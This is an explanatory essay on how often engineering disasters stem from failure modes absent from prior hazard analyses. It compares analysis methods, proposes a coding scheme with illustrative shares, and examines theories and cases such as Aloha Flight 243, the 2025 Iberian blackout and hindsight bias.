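# How often engineering disasters come from failure modes missing from earlier hazard analyses

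## What it means for a failure mode to be absent from a hazard analysis

A hazard analysis is a written attempt, made before an accident, to identify what could go wrong with a system, how bad it would be, and what would prevent it. Engineers do this routinely for chemical plants, reactors, aircraft and spacecraft. In *PHAs* (short for process hazard analyses), Miller and Lakhani (2025) trace the practice to a 1949 US military procedure for working through equipment failures. In 1963, three people at the British firm Imperial Chemical Industries began meeting regularly to critically examine the design of a phenol plant, and their sessions grew into the method that process engineers now rely on most. A 1992 US workplace safety rule then spread it widely.

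When a disaster happens in a system that has had a hazard analysis, people want to know whether the analysis included the failure mode behind it (the specific way in which a part or the whole system went wrong). Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the large American assessment of nuclear accident risk published in 1975, thought the possibility of missing failure modes invalidated the whole study. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, paraphrase the critics as arguing that the real list of scenarios is infinite while any written list is finite, and that the danger lies in what the analysts never thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that any list is incomplete but rejected the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, since an analysis of any replacement would have the same gap. Garrick later named incompleteness as the most prominent criticism of quantitative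 risk analysis.

Nobody can say how often engineering disasters come from failure modes missing from earlier hazard analyses without first defining what counts as "in the analysis", and the answer depends heavily on that definition.

### One tank, five methods

A steel tank that holds a process gas under pressure can serve as an example. A compressor fills the tank, and a controller reads a pressure gauge and stops the compressor at a set level. If the pressure climbs anyway, a relief valve on top should open and vent the gas above the roof. Under the valve, a thin metal membrane called a rupture disk keeps the gas off the valve until the pressure reaches a chosen level and the disk bursts.

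Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through the hardware component by component and records the results in a table. One row might list a relief valve that sticks shut, leaving pressure no way out, with the effect rated severe. Another might list a gauge that reads low, so the compressor keeps running. Analysts can easily miss problems that require two failures at once, or that occur without any part breaking. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that this kind of analysis is valid only if components behave the same alone as they do together and no feedback loops connect them. One of their examples, which has no obvious row in a table of broken parts, is Mars Polar Lander, the NASA probe lost in 1999. Sensors on its legs gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This behaviour was expected, but the software requirements omitted it, so the software interpreted the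 signals as touchdown and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from the process and its drawings. A team takes each section of the plant and applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to what should be happening there. "More pressure" in the tank leads to a cause (the compressor does not stop), a consequence (the tank is overpressurised) and a safeguard (the relief valve). Corrosion of the wall may leave the pressure, flow and temperature normal until the metal fails, so the team can miss it unless somebody asks about moisture in the gas. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, say that researchers recognised early on that the method represents human error and organisational failure poorly, and that no team can guarantee it has reviewed every possibility. They add that the work is tiring, and that productivity falls so much after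 a morning session that the recommended limit is half a day. Miller and Lakhani describe teams that dismiss a severe scenario as "double jeopardy" because it would take several independent failures at once, although major accidents have rarely come from a single failure.

A fault tree works in the other direction, from the disaster down to its causes. The analyst picks a top event, here "tank ruptures", and breaks it into the combinations of events that could produce it. The tank might rupture because the compressor runs on *and* the relief valve stays shut, *or* because corrosion weakens the wall until ordinary pressure splits it. The branches stop at component failures, which mark the limit of the analysis according to *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, distinguish two choices that the analyst makes before drawing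 the tree. The external boundary of the system determines how comprehensive the analysis will be, and the limit of resolution determines how detailed it will be. Either choice can leave a failure mode out of the tree, and so can the choice of top event. For example, if the relief valve works as designed but sprays hot gas over someone on the roof, the tree has no branch for the injury because the tank has not ruptured.

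A hazard analysis can miss a failure mode because of where the analyst drew the system boundary. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the rental cars would not start at the other end, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. An analyst who drew the boundary around only the car, or only the ferry, would have had little reason to think of this failure.

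System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method Leveson and Thomas teach, is meant for cases like these. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the system states that lead to them, draws the system as a set of control loops, and then considers four ways each command could be unsafe. In the tank example, the controller might never send "stop" at high pressure, send "start" while a technician has the tank open, send "stop" after the pressure has passed the limit, or hold a vent open for too short a time. Finally, the analyst works out how each could happen. For example, a technician might close the line to the gauge for cleaning and forget to reopen it. The gauge and controller would both still work, but the controller would keep receiving a safe pressure reading even when the pressure in the tank was high.

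Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the scenarios the others found and many more. They are not neutral, and for evidence they refer readers to workshop presentations. They concede that a diagram of control loops does not usually show which objects stand close together or how a fire would spread, so it may leave out a burning tank that heats the one next to it. Researchers are also still working on the method's completeness. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, presents a more formal way of writing scenarios, and one of its stated goals is to let reviewers check completeness and find gaps.

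Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) adds numbers to a hazard analysis. Kaplan and Garrick define risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. The answer is a list of triplets, each with a scenario, a probability and a measure of damage. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still describes the calculation in those terms. If, to use invented figures, the tank's compressor fails to stop once in ten years and its relief valve fails to open once in a hundred demands, the two failures together cause 0.001 ruptures a year. Corrosion adds 0.0002 a year, which brings the total to 0.0012, or one rupture in about 830 years.

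Now suppose the rupture disk has a pinhole, a leak that Miller and Lakhani say teams often overlook. Gas seeps through the hole into the space between the disk and the valve, where pressure builds up and pushes back on the disk, so it no longer bursts when it should. If that happened on one demand in twenty, it would add 0.005 ruptures a year, about four times the calculated total. An analyst who never thought of pinholes has in effect entered zero for them, and the calculated figure of one rupture in 830 years doesn't show the omission.

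*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, calls this problem completeness uncertainty and distinguishes known omissions from unknown ones. Known omissions occur when a plant has no earthquake model, when it chooses not to model accidents during shutdown, or when analysts drop a contributor because they believe its share of the risk is negligible. An analyst can put an upper bound on a known omission and show that it is small. Nobody can do that for an unknown one, so the guidance relies on other protections such as safety margins. *Risk Acceptance Personality Paradigm*, a NASA paper by Massie and Morris, states that none of these methods can model what the assessor does not know.

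### Five codes and three shares

The regulators' division into known and unknown omissions is almost enough for counting accidents, but it leaves out the many disasters that come from failure modes the hazard analysis listed. Five codes cover both omitted and listed failure modes. The last column of the table gives an invented set of ten accidents.

| Code | Situation before the accident | The tank as an example | Accidents |
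|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Nobody had described the failure mode | The steel cracks by a chemical route new to metallurgy | 1 |
| Unlisted | Someone, somewhere, had described it, but the system's own analysis lacked it | A pinhole in the disk disables the relief valve | 2 |
| Underrated | The analysis included it but wrongly dismissed it as too unlikely or too mild to matter | Analysts expected the wall to last sixty years, and damp gas eats through it in eight | 4 |
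| Accepted | The analysis included it and rated it serious, and it still had no adequate control | The team asked for a second relief valve, and the owner never bought one | 2 |
| Unanalysed | The system had no relevant hazard analysis | A workshop welded the tank together and started using it | 1 |

The unanalysed accident is excluded because a failure mode can't be missing from an analysis that was never done, which leaves nine accidents. The strict share counts only accidents with unknown failure modes, which is 1 in 9 (11%). The standard share also includes those with unlisted failure modes, which brings it to 3 in 9 (33%). The broad share adds those with underrated failure modes, for a total of 7 in 9 (78%).

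So one writer could say that engineers had failed to foresee barely a tenth of these accidents, and another could say more than three quarters, with both counting correctly. The strict share reflects the limits of what anyone knew. The standard share follows the plain reading of "missing from the hazard analysis". The broad share suits a manager who acts on the analysis, for whom a danger wrongly rated as negligible is in effect missing. The result also depends on how the unanalysed case is handled, since counting the workshop's tank as one more danger missing from the list would make the standard share 4 in 10. With only nine accidents, reclassifying one shifts a share by 11 percentage points, which is a reason to be wary of percentages from small sets of famous disasters.

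Some accidents are hard to code. One example, from Drouin and colleagues, is an accident caused by a failure mode that analysts had dropped as negligible. If the analysts recorded that they had considered it and why they set it aside, the failure mode was in the analysis and the accident is coded as underrated; if they left no record, it is coded as unlisted. Accidents outside an analysis's scope are treated similarly. If a plant has a PRA for full-power operation only and the accident happens during shutdown, the accident is coded as unlisted, or as unknown if nobody anywhere had described the failure mode. It stays in the count because the plant did have an analysis, which left something out.

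Accidents in which a safeguard failed are harder to classify. Miller and Lakhani observe that when an incident occurs, either the team never identified the hazard, or at least one safeguard failed or was never really a safeguard. In the pinhole example, the HAZOP record lists overpressure as a hazard for the tank and the relief valve as the safeguard, yet the tank bursts from overpressure. It would be odd to call this a listed failure mode, since the team believed the valve would open and had no entry for what stopped it. The code therefore has to depend on how the analysis treated whatever defeated the safeguard. The accident is unlisted if the team had no entry for pinholes, underrated if it had an entry but thought them vanishingly rare, and accepted if it rated them as serious and nobody did anything about them.

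### How specific an entry has to be

The pinhole case already shows the main difficulty. Whether the accident was "in the analysis" depends on how finely one describes the accident. Here are four descriptions of the same event:

- The tank lost containment.
- The tank burst from overpressure.
- The tank burst from overpressure because the relief valve did not relieve it.
- Gas leaked through a pinhole in the disk and held it shut, while the compressor ran on because a technician had closed the line to the gauge.

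Almost every hazard analysis of a pressurised tank includes something as general as "loss of containment", but almost none includes the exact chain of events that leads to a particular accident. A researcher who accepts the general entry as a match will find that engineers foresee nearly everything, while one who requires the exact chain will find that they foresee almost nothing. Because the results depend so heavily on the level of detail required, neither is much evidence of how well engineers anticipate failures.

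There is no natural level of detail for defining a failure mode. Kaplan and Garrick point out that what analysts call scenarios are categories of scenarios. "Pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. Every row in a hazard analysis is a category like this, and someone chose how broad to make it.

Practitioners do have views on when a bundle is too big. Miller and Lakhani's list of common misses begins with "potential overpressurization." A vessel at 1.3 times its maximum allowable pressure will probably bulge a little at worst, but at 3.5 times it is almost certain to burst. The two cases need different protection, and an entry that doesn't distinguish them helps with neither. Miller and Lakhani suggest instead naming the vessel, giving its design pressure (2 bar) and the pressure it might reach (above 2.6 bar), explaining that one exposure would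 probably do no harm but repeated ones could cause fatigue and a leak, and adding that the contents are flammable. Someone who reads that entry knows to count the exposures and inspect for cracks, whereas the original phrase would only lead them to fit a relief valve, which they had probably done already.

That suggests a rule, which applies to every case and count from here on. A failure mode counts as listed if the entry was specific enough to point to a control that would have stopped the accident. "Loss of containment" fails because it points to no particular control. "Overpressure" also fails because it points to a relief valve, which would not have stopped this accident with a pinhole in the disk. "Pinhole in the rupture disk" passes because it points to a gauge between the disk and the valve that would show the pressure building up, and the entry doesn't need to mention the technician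 or the compressor.

An entry can also pass without naming any cause. When a team can't work out how a severe event could start, Miller and Lakhani advise assuming that it does and asking what would detect it and limit the harm. Their example is a compressor that vibrates until something breaks and gas escapes. Nobody can say what would start the vibration, but the entry still leads to vibration sensors and gas detectors, which would work whatever the cause. In an extreme case, an entry that led to a blast wall around the tank would cover ruptures by mechanisms that nobody has yet described. Passing such entries seems right, because the purpose of the list is to get controls into place, and an engineer can protect people from a rupture without knowing what would cause it.

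A failure mode does not count as listed if the analysis covers it only with a catch-all category. Kaplan and Garrick proposed such a category in answer to critics of the Reactor Safety Study. They would add a row called "other" to the table of scenarios, to hold every scenario not listed elsewhere, which makes the list logically complete. They thought analysts could give this row a probability by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence. Analysts would always have one piece of evidence, which is that nothing in the row has happened yet, or it would have its own row. This is a sensible way to keep the total risk estimate from being too low, but engineers cannot tell from it what to install.

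The Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts during a ground test in 1967, illustrates the rule. Massie and Morris quote the Senate testimony of Frank Borman, himself an astronaut. He said crews had studied fire in flight extensively and had a procedure for it, mainly venting the cabin to vacuum. But none of them had fully grasped the danger of ignition in a pure oxygen atmosphere, and nobody had classified the test as hazardous. Cabin fire in flight had therefore been listed, but the rule counts the fire that happened as unlisted because a cabin on a launch pad cannot be vented to vacuum.

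Massie and Morris treat it as a case of engineers who did not know what they did not know. That leaves two codes open. Someone outside the programme could already have described the failure mode clearly, which would make it unlisted, and Borman's testimony cannot settle whether anyone had. The phrase "would have stopped the accident" is a weaker part of the rule, because it requires someone who knows what happened to judge what would have happened otherwise. Hindsight bias (the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was) can make that person more likely to choose "listed".

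### Modes, accidents and risk

Even with perfect coding, the "share missing" can mean three things: the share of possible failure modes that the analysis lacked, which measures how complete its list was; the share of accidents that came from missing modes; or the share of risk that came from them, which also accounts for how severe the accidents are. An experiment can estimate how complete a list is by testing analysts on a system whose hazards are already known to the experimenters. Accident records provide evidence only about accidents, and the share of accidents from missing modes can differ greatly from the share of modes that were missing.

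Suppose a system has 100 failure modes, each of which would cause one accident per century without controls. The analysts list 90 of them, and the engineers install controls that cut the accident rate for those 90 by 95%. They do nothing about the other 10 because they don't know about them. Over the next century, the 90 listed modes cause 4.5 accidents (90 × 0.05) and the 10 unlisted modes cause 10, so 69% of the 14.5 accidents come from failure modes missing from the analysis.

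The hazard list was 90% complete and prevented more than 85 of 100 accidents. Yet a commission investigating the accidents that still happened would find that most came from failure modes nobody had written down, and it might well conclude that hazard analysis does not work.

The result depends strongly on how good the controls are. If $u$ is the fraction of modes that the list lacks and $c$ is the cut that controls achieve on the rest, the share of accidents from unlisted modes is

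$$\frac{u}{u + (1-u)(1-c)}$$

With the list fixed at 90 modes out of 100:

| Cut achieved on listed modes | Accidents from listed modes | Accidents from unlisted modes | Unlisted share of accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 50% | 45 | 10 | 18% |
| 80% | 18 | 10 | 36% |
| 95% | 4.5 | 10 | 69% |
| 99% | 0.9 | 10 | 92% |

An operator with careless maintenance, in the 50% row, has 55 accidents, 18% of them from unlisted failure modes, while a careful operator, in the 95% row, has 14.5 accidents, 69% of them from unlisted modes. Ranking the two by unlisted share would make the careful operator look worse, even though it has far fewer accidents. Similarly, an industry's unlisted share may rise over the decades because the industry is getting worse at foreseeing failures or because it is getting better at controlling the ones it foresees.

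The example is built to make the effect large, and two of its assumptions are questionable. First, it assumes that controls do nothing about unlisted modes. Real plants have blast walls, alert operators and thick steel, which protect against many kinds of failure. If these general defences prevented half of the unlisted accidents, unlisted modes would cause 5 of the remaining 9.5 accidents, or 53%. Second, it assumes that all modes are equally likely, whereas analysts presumably think of common failures more readily than rare ones. If instead each unlisted mode were only a tenth as likely as a listed one, the 10 unlisted modes would together cause one accident per century, and their share would fall to 18%.

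The share of risk from unlisted modes can also differ from their share of accidents. In the example of 14.5 accidents, if each accident from an unlisted mode costs $1 million and each from a listed mode costs $20 million, the unlisted modes account for 69% of the accidents and 10% of the losses. If the two costs are swapped, they account for 98% of the losses. A count of accidents can't distinguish these two cases. Kaplan and Garrick would also object to the arithmetic, because multiplying probability by damage treats a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance as the same thing. They held that risk is the whole curve of how likely each level of damage is. On that view, there may be no single "share of risk" to report, only a share at each level of severity.

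Researchers have accident records to work from, so they will mostly use the formula in reverse, to estimate what fraction of failure modes the analyses missed. Suppose a survey finds a standard share of one third, as in the invented set of nine. If controls had cut accidents from listed modes by half, the analyses missed about 20% of the failure modes, but if controls had cut those accidents by 95%, the figure would be about 2.4%.

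## Theories of why some accidents are not foreseen

Since the 1970s, sociologists and engineers have proposed several explanations for why analysts miss failure modes. They disagree mostly about whether a more careful analyst could have found the missing failure mode, which affects whether an accident should be coded as unknown, unlisted or underrated.

### Normal accidents

The best-known explanation comes from *Normal Accidents* (1984), by the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow. Every large system has small faults, such as stuck valves, blown fuses and warning lights that nobody can see. Engineers can't remove them all and mostly don't need to, since each is harmless alone. But Perrow argued that small faults can combine in ways no designer expected, and that a few combinations wreck the whole system. He called these failures normal accidents. His main example was the 1979 accident at the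 Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which he explained as a coincidence of minor faults in a filter, some valves and two indicator lights.

Perrow thought systems were prone to such accidents when they had both interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer 2010) illustrates both terms. An assembly line is linear, meaning that each step affects the next and people can see what is happening even when it goes wrong. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators don't expect or can't see. A sheet of advanced composite material is simple in this sense, however sophisticated it is. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so one event leads to the next quickly and automatically, and people have little time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because the collapse of its sociology department would not immediately bring down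 physics. Perrow classed nuclear plants and large aircraft as both highly complex and tightly coupled.

The claim that combinations outrun any list is a matter of arithmetic. Take a system with 1,000 components, each of which can fail in one way. An FMEA needs 1,000 rows to cover the single failures. The number of pairs is

$$\frac{1000 \times 999}{2} = 499{,}500$$

and the number of triples is

$$\frac{1000 \times 999 \times 998}{6} = 166{,}167{,}000$$

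An analyst who spent one minute on each row and worked 2,000 hours a year would finish the single failures in about two days, the pairs in a little over four years, and the triples in nearly 1,400 years. Triples that are each very unlikely can together pose a real danger. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster in a given year (an invented figure), some triple would cause a disaster about every six years on average.

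This arithmetic is less damaging to hazard analysis than it looks, because most triples do nothing and analysts do not have to examine them one at a time. A fault tree limits them to combinations that could produce the disaster, and one blast wall may protect against thousands of triples. For Perrow's argument to hold, many combinations must also get past such general defences. Tight coupling makes this plausible because it leaves operators little time to think, and an operator who has that time is one of the most general defences.

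Perrow wrote in 1982 that accidents of this kind "cannot be prevented" and that the only complete protection is not to build certain systems. He called them "normal" because he considered them inevitable in such systems, not because he thought they were common. As Downer points out, Perrow held that most accidents were not normal ones, so his theory does not support the view that most disasters are unforeseeable. He excluded Bhopal, Chernobyl and the space shuttle Challenger. When one failure led to others along predictable lines, he called the result a component failure accident and blamed institutions that had been careless about tests, inspections or measurements.

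### Warnings that nobody acted on

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, had already given a different explanation in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He reviewed a series of disasters and found that warnings had preceded all of them. People had the relevant information, but it was scattered among them, or they misread or ignored it. Turner called these disasters failures of foresight. He accepted that acting on the warnings might be very hard in practice, but he thought somebody could in principle have done so. Later researchers studied why people fail to act on warnings. Diane Vaughan, for example, coined "normalization of deviance" for the way an organisation gradually accepts a warning sign as routine.

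Perrow's side could reply that the warnings Turner described are recognizable only in hindsight. Suppose a plant logs 2,000 minor faults in a year and then explodes. Investigators trace the explosion to four of the faults, and those four now look like ignored warnings, although nothing distinguished them from the other 1,996 at the time. Turner started with disasters and worked backwards, so his cases don't include plants that had the same faults but didn't explode.

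Turner's finding is also limited evidence about the codes, because a warning does not always describe the failure mode. Some of Turner's warnings presumably did, such as a memo from an engineer who had worked out what would happen, and these rule out the code "unknown". A log entry recording that a valve stuck does not rule it out, because the entry does not describe how a stuck valve could destroy the plant.

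### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Downer thinks Perrow and Turner both wrongly assume that, apart from normal accidents, a disaster with technical causes is foreseeable if engineers do their work properly. His counterexample is an accident that, by his account, happened even though the engineers had done their work properly.

On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 left Hilo in Hawaii and climbed to 24,000 feet, where eighteen feet of the fuselage tore off. The pilots landed the plane, but a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, was swept out and died, and 65 other people were injured. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that salt water had got between badly bonded aluminium sheets in the skin. Corrosion pushed the sheets apart. This stressed the rivets, and fatigue cracks grew around the rivet holes.

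Boeing's engineers knew about fatigue cracks and relied on two protections. They expected a crack to grow slowly enough for inspectors to find it. If inspectors missed it, a grid of straps in the skin, ten inches apart, was meant to stop a tear from spreading, so that a single panel would flap open and let the pressure out. The design allowed for tears of up to 40 inches, a figure the engineers reached by assuming that the worst damage would come from a broken engine blade. When they tested it by driving two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage, the straps held.

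They had not expected many tiny cracks along one row of rivets to join suddenly into a crack longer than 40 inches, which the straps could not contain. The industry knew about small cracks at many rivet holes, which engineers called multiple site damage, but did not regard them as a serious safety problem. It believed that such cracks could not grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between two inspections. Boeing's confidence in the fuselage was supported by a test in which it pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of cycles in the design life, without producing a major crack. But the test fuselage was new, properly bonded and kept in a dry laboratory, while the Aloha aircraft dated from 1969 and had spent years flying short routes in salt air.

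Downer defines an epistemic accident as one that happens because a technical belief turns out to be false, even though people had good reasons to hold it. He argues that such accidents must exist because engineers have to simplify in order to test anything, so even their best-supported beliefs might be wrong, and some machines depend on beliefs that are wrong. He expects epistemic accidents mainly in new kinds of technology, and he expects them to recur until somebody finds the cause. After a de Havilland Comet airliner broke up in 1954, investigators could not recover enough of it to learn that its square windows concentrated stress, and a second Comet broke up within four months. Normal accidents should be different, because the same coincidence of small faults is unlikely to happen twice and engineers learn nothing new from it about parts such as valves.

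Even if all this is true, Flight 243 may not belong in the strict share. The industry had considered multiple site damage and judged it too slow to matter, which fits the code "underrated", much like the tank wall that analysts expected to last sixty years. An entry reading "small cracks at many rivet holes" also points to a control, which is to look for the cracks and replace the joint. The case for "unknown" depends on describing the failure mode more narrowly, as cracks that link up suddenly and defeat the straps, so the level-of-detail problem arises again. The control-based rule favours "underrated", although Downer describes tests and beliefs, and the code should depend on what the written analysis contained.

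Accident investigators blamed the airline's maintenance programme, though the airline objected that it had complied with every federal requirement. Downer grants that informed readers may prefer the investigators' explanation, but says that he uses the accident as an illustration and that his argument would stand without it. His claim that epistemic accidents exist would stand, but the argument doesn't support any claim about how many there are. Downer says only that they are a subset of a much larger pool of avoidable accidents.

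### Objections to Perrow

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist and persistent critic of Perrow, objected that whether an accident counts as normal is open to interpretation, that the category covers few accidents, and that it offers little help in preventing any. He wrote a paper on whether Three Mile Island itself was a normal accident.

Downer answers each point. He treats the normal accident as an ideal type, which can be useful even if people argue about particular cases. He doesn't see the theory's narrow scope as a defect, because the theory was only ever about some accidents. He also thinks it is useful to know in advance that some accidents can't be prevented, because that bears on whether to build the system at all. These are reasonable defences of the concept, but they don't help anyone who wants to count normal accidents, because a count needs different people to classify the same accident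 in the same way. Perrow's book includes accidents caused by a faulty cargo door on the DC-10 airliner among its recurring normal accidents. Downer argues that the door was a single point of failure, which makes these component failure accidents by Perrow's own definition, and elsewhere in the same paper he suggests they were epistemic accidents. Downer is sympathetic to Perrow's theory, so his disagreement with Perrow's own examples gives some support to Hopkins's criticism.

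The high-reliability school, which began with a group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations where people do dangerous and closely interlocking work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and asked what they had in common. Its members argue, against Perrow, that good management can make up for complexity and tight coupling. His defenders can reply that an inevitable accident may not have happened yet. A record of safe years limits how frequent such accidents can be, but it can't show that the frequency is zero.

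The high-reliability school and Perrow may disagree less than they seem to. As in the earlier example of the careful and careless operators, operators who control listed hazards better have fewer accidents, but a larger share of those accidents come from unlisted hazards. The high-reliability school could therefore be right about the number of accidents, even if the remaining ones increasingly resemble the kind Perrow described.

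Nancy Leveson, the engineer behind STPA, disagrees with Perrow about what such accidents require. Perrow's normal accidents need several small failures, whereas the accidents that most interest Leveson can happen when every part does what its designers specified, because the combination is unsafe, as with Mars Polar Lander. Naghshbandi, Varga and Dolan (2020) describe a similar idea in *Review of emergent behaviours of systems comparable to infrastructure systems*, a study for the UK's National Infrastructure Commission. They define an emergent failure as one in which a system made up of other systems fails although none of those systems does. They think an analyst could have traced the causes of some emergent failures beforehand from the behaviour of the parts, but that nobody could have imagined the causes of others. They also think the unimaginable kind is growing. Their five case studies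 can't confirm that, because they chose only good examples of emergent failure that had a known explanation.

Leveson is more optimistic than Perrow because she expects STPA to find many of the interactions that older methods miss. If she is right, many accidents that look unforeseeable come from hazards that analysts could have identified but did not list.

### What the theories imply for the shares

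None of these writers gives a figure. The table sets out what their arguments imply if one takes them at their word.

| Account | Why analysts miss the failure mode | Strict share | Standard share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perrow | Too many combinations of small faults | Low overall, higher in complex, tightly coupled systems | Not much above the strict share if analysts do ordinary work well |
| Turner | Information is scattered or people misread it | Close to zero | High if warnings never reached the analysts, low if analysts dismissed them |
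| Downer | A well-supported belief is false | Above zero, mostly in new technology | Slightly higher, with many cases appearing only in the broad share |
| High-reliability school | The organisation stops looking for trouble | Low | Rises as the organisation gets better at controlling listed hazards |
| Leveson | The method looks only for broken parts | Low | High with older methods, lower with STPA |

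All of these theories allow for a low strict share, so finding one would not help distinguish between them. A high strict share would count against all of them, most clearly Turner's. The standard share is more informative, although a high one fits both Turner's theory and Leveson's. Distinguishing between those two would require knowing whether a better method or better communication would have got the missing failure mode into the hazard analysis.

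### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 can show how well each explanation fits a case that none of its proponents had in mind, though a single accident can't test a claim about what share of accidents are of a given kind. I​nvestigators described the blackout as the first of its kind. It cut off power to about 55 million people in Spain, Portugal and part of France, according to Bialek (2026). He concludes that renewable generation was not in itself the cause, and blames several technical weaknesses in a system whose operators had not adapted it enough to a changing mix of generation.

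Grid operators have to keep voltage within a certain range. Lightly loaded transmission lines raise it, and equipment that absorbs reactive power (power that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work) lowers it. Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran with reactive power tied to their output, so when a plant reduced its output, it also absorbed less reactive power, and voltage rose. Plants also disconnect automatically when voltage gets too high. A disconnected plant absorbs no reactive power, so voltage rises further and the next plant disconnects.

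Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes how the Iberian blackout unfolded, based on the final report by an expert panel of European grid operators and regulators. Shortly after noon, power on the Iberian grid began to oscillate. Operators reduced exports and reconnected lines, which calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped and disconnected 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW was lost near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW more over the next two seconds. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France had also disconnected. Operators still had reactors (coils that absorb reactive power) available, but they had to switch them on by hand. About 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the European association of grid operators.

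Spain and Portugal both had system defence plans, which set out automatic actions to stop a disturbance from spreading. The plans worked as designed but did not stop the blackout. Power Magazine reports that they dealt mainly with threats to frequency. When generation falls short, frequency drops, and the plan disconnects customers to restore the balance. The panel found the plans "not sufficiently equipped to prevent a fast, overvoltage-induced cascading collapse" and recommended that they also cover fast voltage changes. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, likewise said that the defence systems activated as planned but could not isolate an incident of this nature. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US research institute EPRI, raises the possibility that disconnecting customers did harm, because it can push voltage up.

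The defence plans had no effective response to cascading overvoltage, which is good evidence that they omitted this failure mode, though a defence plan lists responses, and hazards only indirectly. Spain also had a risk-preparedness plan for the electricity sector. The *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025), from the Spanish committee for the analysis of the electricity crisis, mentions that plan as the basis for declaring an emergency that day. If the plan adequately covered overvoltage, the code for this case would change from "unlisted" to "underrated" or "accepted".

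The argument that the failure mode in the 2025 Iberian blackout was unknown rests on its novelty. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the event as the first blackout in the continental European grid in which generators disconnected one after another as voltage rose. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) adds that the overvoltage occurred at substations where transmission operators could not observe it. But the failure mode could have been described before it caused a blackout in continental Europe, and there were plenty of signs of it. EPRI reports that voltage on the Spanish grid had repeatedly exceeded its limits in previous years, sometimes disconnecting generators or customers, and mentions normalization of deviance in this connection. It adds that, ten to twenty years earlier, almost all other grids with a lot of renewable power had stopped running those plants the way Spain did. Iberdrola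 and Endesa, which own power plants in Spain, paid for EPRI's review and have an interest in drawing attention to the grid operator's part. However, ENTSO-E's own panel noted close similarities with the causes of a 2024 grid incident in southeast Europe, according to Power Magazine.

A fix was already planned when the blackout happened. In a presentation a few weeks later, EPRI (2025) noted that Spanish rules had for many years required renewable plants to be able to control voltage, but that nobody had used this capability and the operator was due to start using it in the last quarter of 2025.

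Perrow's theory fits the speed of the collapse and the number of interacting weaknesses, none of which would have caused it alone. It fits less well with the panel's conclusion that existing technology could prevent a repeat. The blackout also did not require a billion-to-one coincidence once the voltage had started to rise out of control, because each disconnection made the next more likely. There is little sign of the kind of false engineering theory Downer describes, since engineers understood the physics. Turner's account fits better, because the relevant knowledge was spread across the grid operator, distribution companies, plant owners and makers of rooftop solar equipment. Leveson's also fits well. Disconnecting a plant at high voltage protects the plant but can endanger the grid, and the measures against oscillation worked but made the voltage problem worse. The blackout is not a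 pure example of her theory, though, because some plants had incorrect protection settings and disconnected too early.

"Unlisted" is the best provisional code for the blackout, so the blackout counts toward the standard share but not the strict one. Even a simple hazard analysis entry such as "plants disconnect on overvoltage and push the voltage higher" would have pointed to the need for more and faster capacity to absorb reactive power. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of this capacity could have prevented the cascade.

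## Hindsight bias and the coding of causes as foreseen or unforeseen

Anyone who codes the Iberian blackout already knows that high voltage brought the grid down, so an earlier remark about high voltage is likely to look like a warning. If coders often read documents this way, they will classify too many failure modes as foreseen and report too low a share as unforeseen. Psychologists have measured hindsight bias many times, but mostly in settings far from engineering, so their experiments are better evidence for the direction of this error than for its size.

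### Judgements with and without the outcome

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, Fischhoff (2003) gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group judged the probability of four possible outcomes from the passage alone. Four other groups did the same after also reading a sentence that said which outcome had happened, which was false for three of the groups. Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and students who had read that the British won gave it 57%. In all 24 comparisons, students rated an outcome as more likely if they had read that it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed less likely beforehand.

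Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who knew no outcome rated it 4.3 and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Accident coders make the same kind of judgement when they search old files for warnings.

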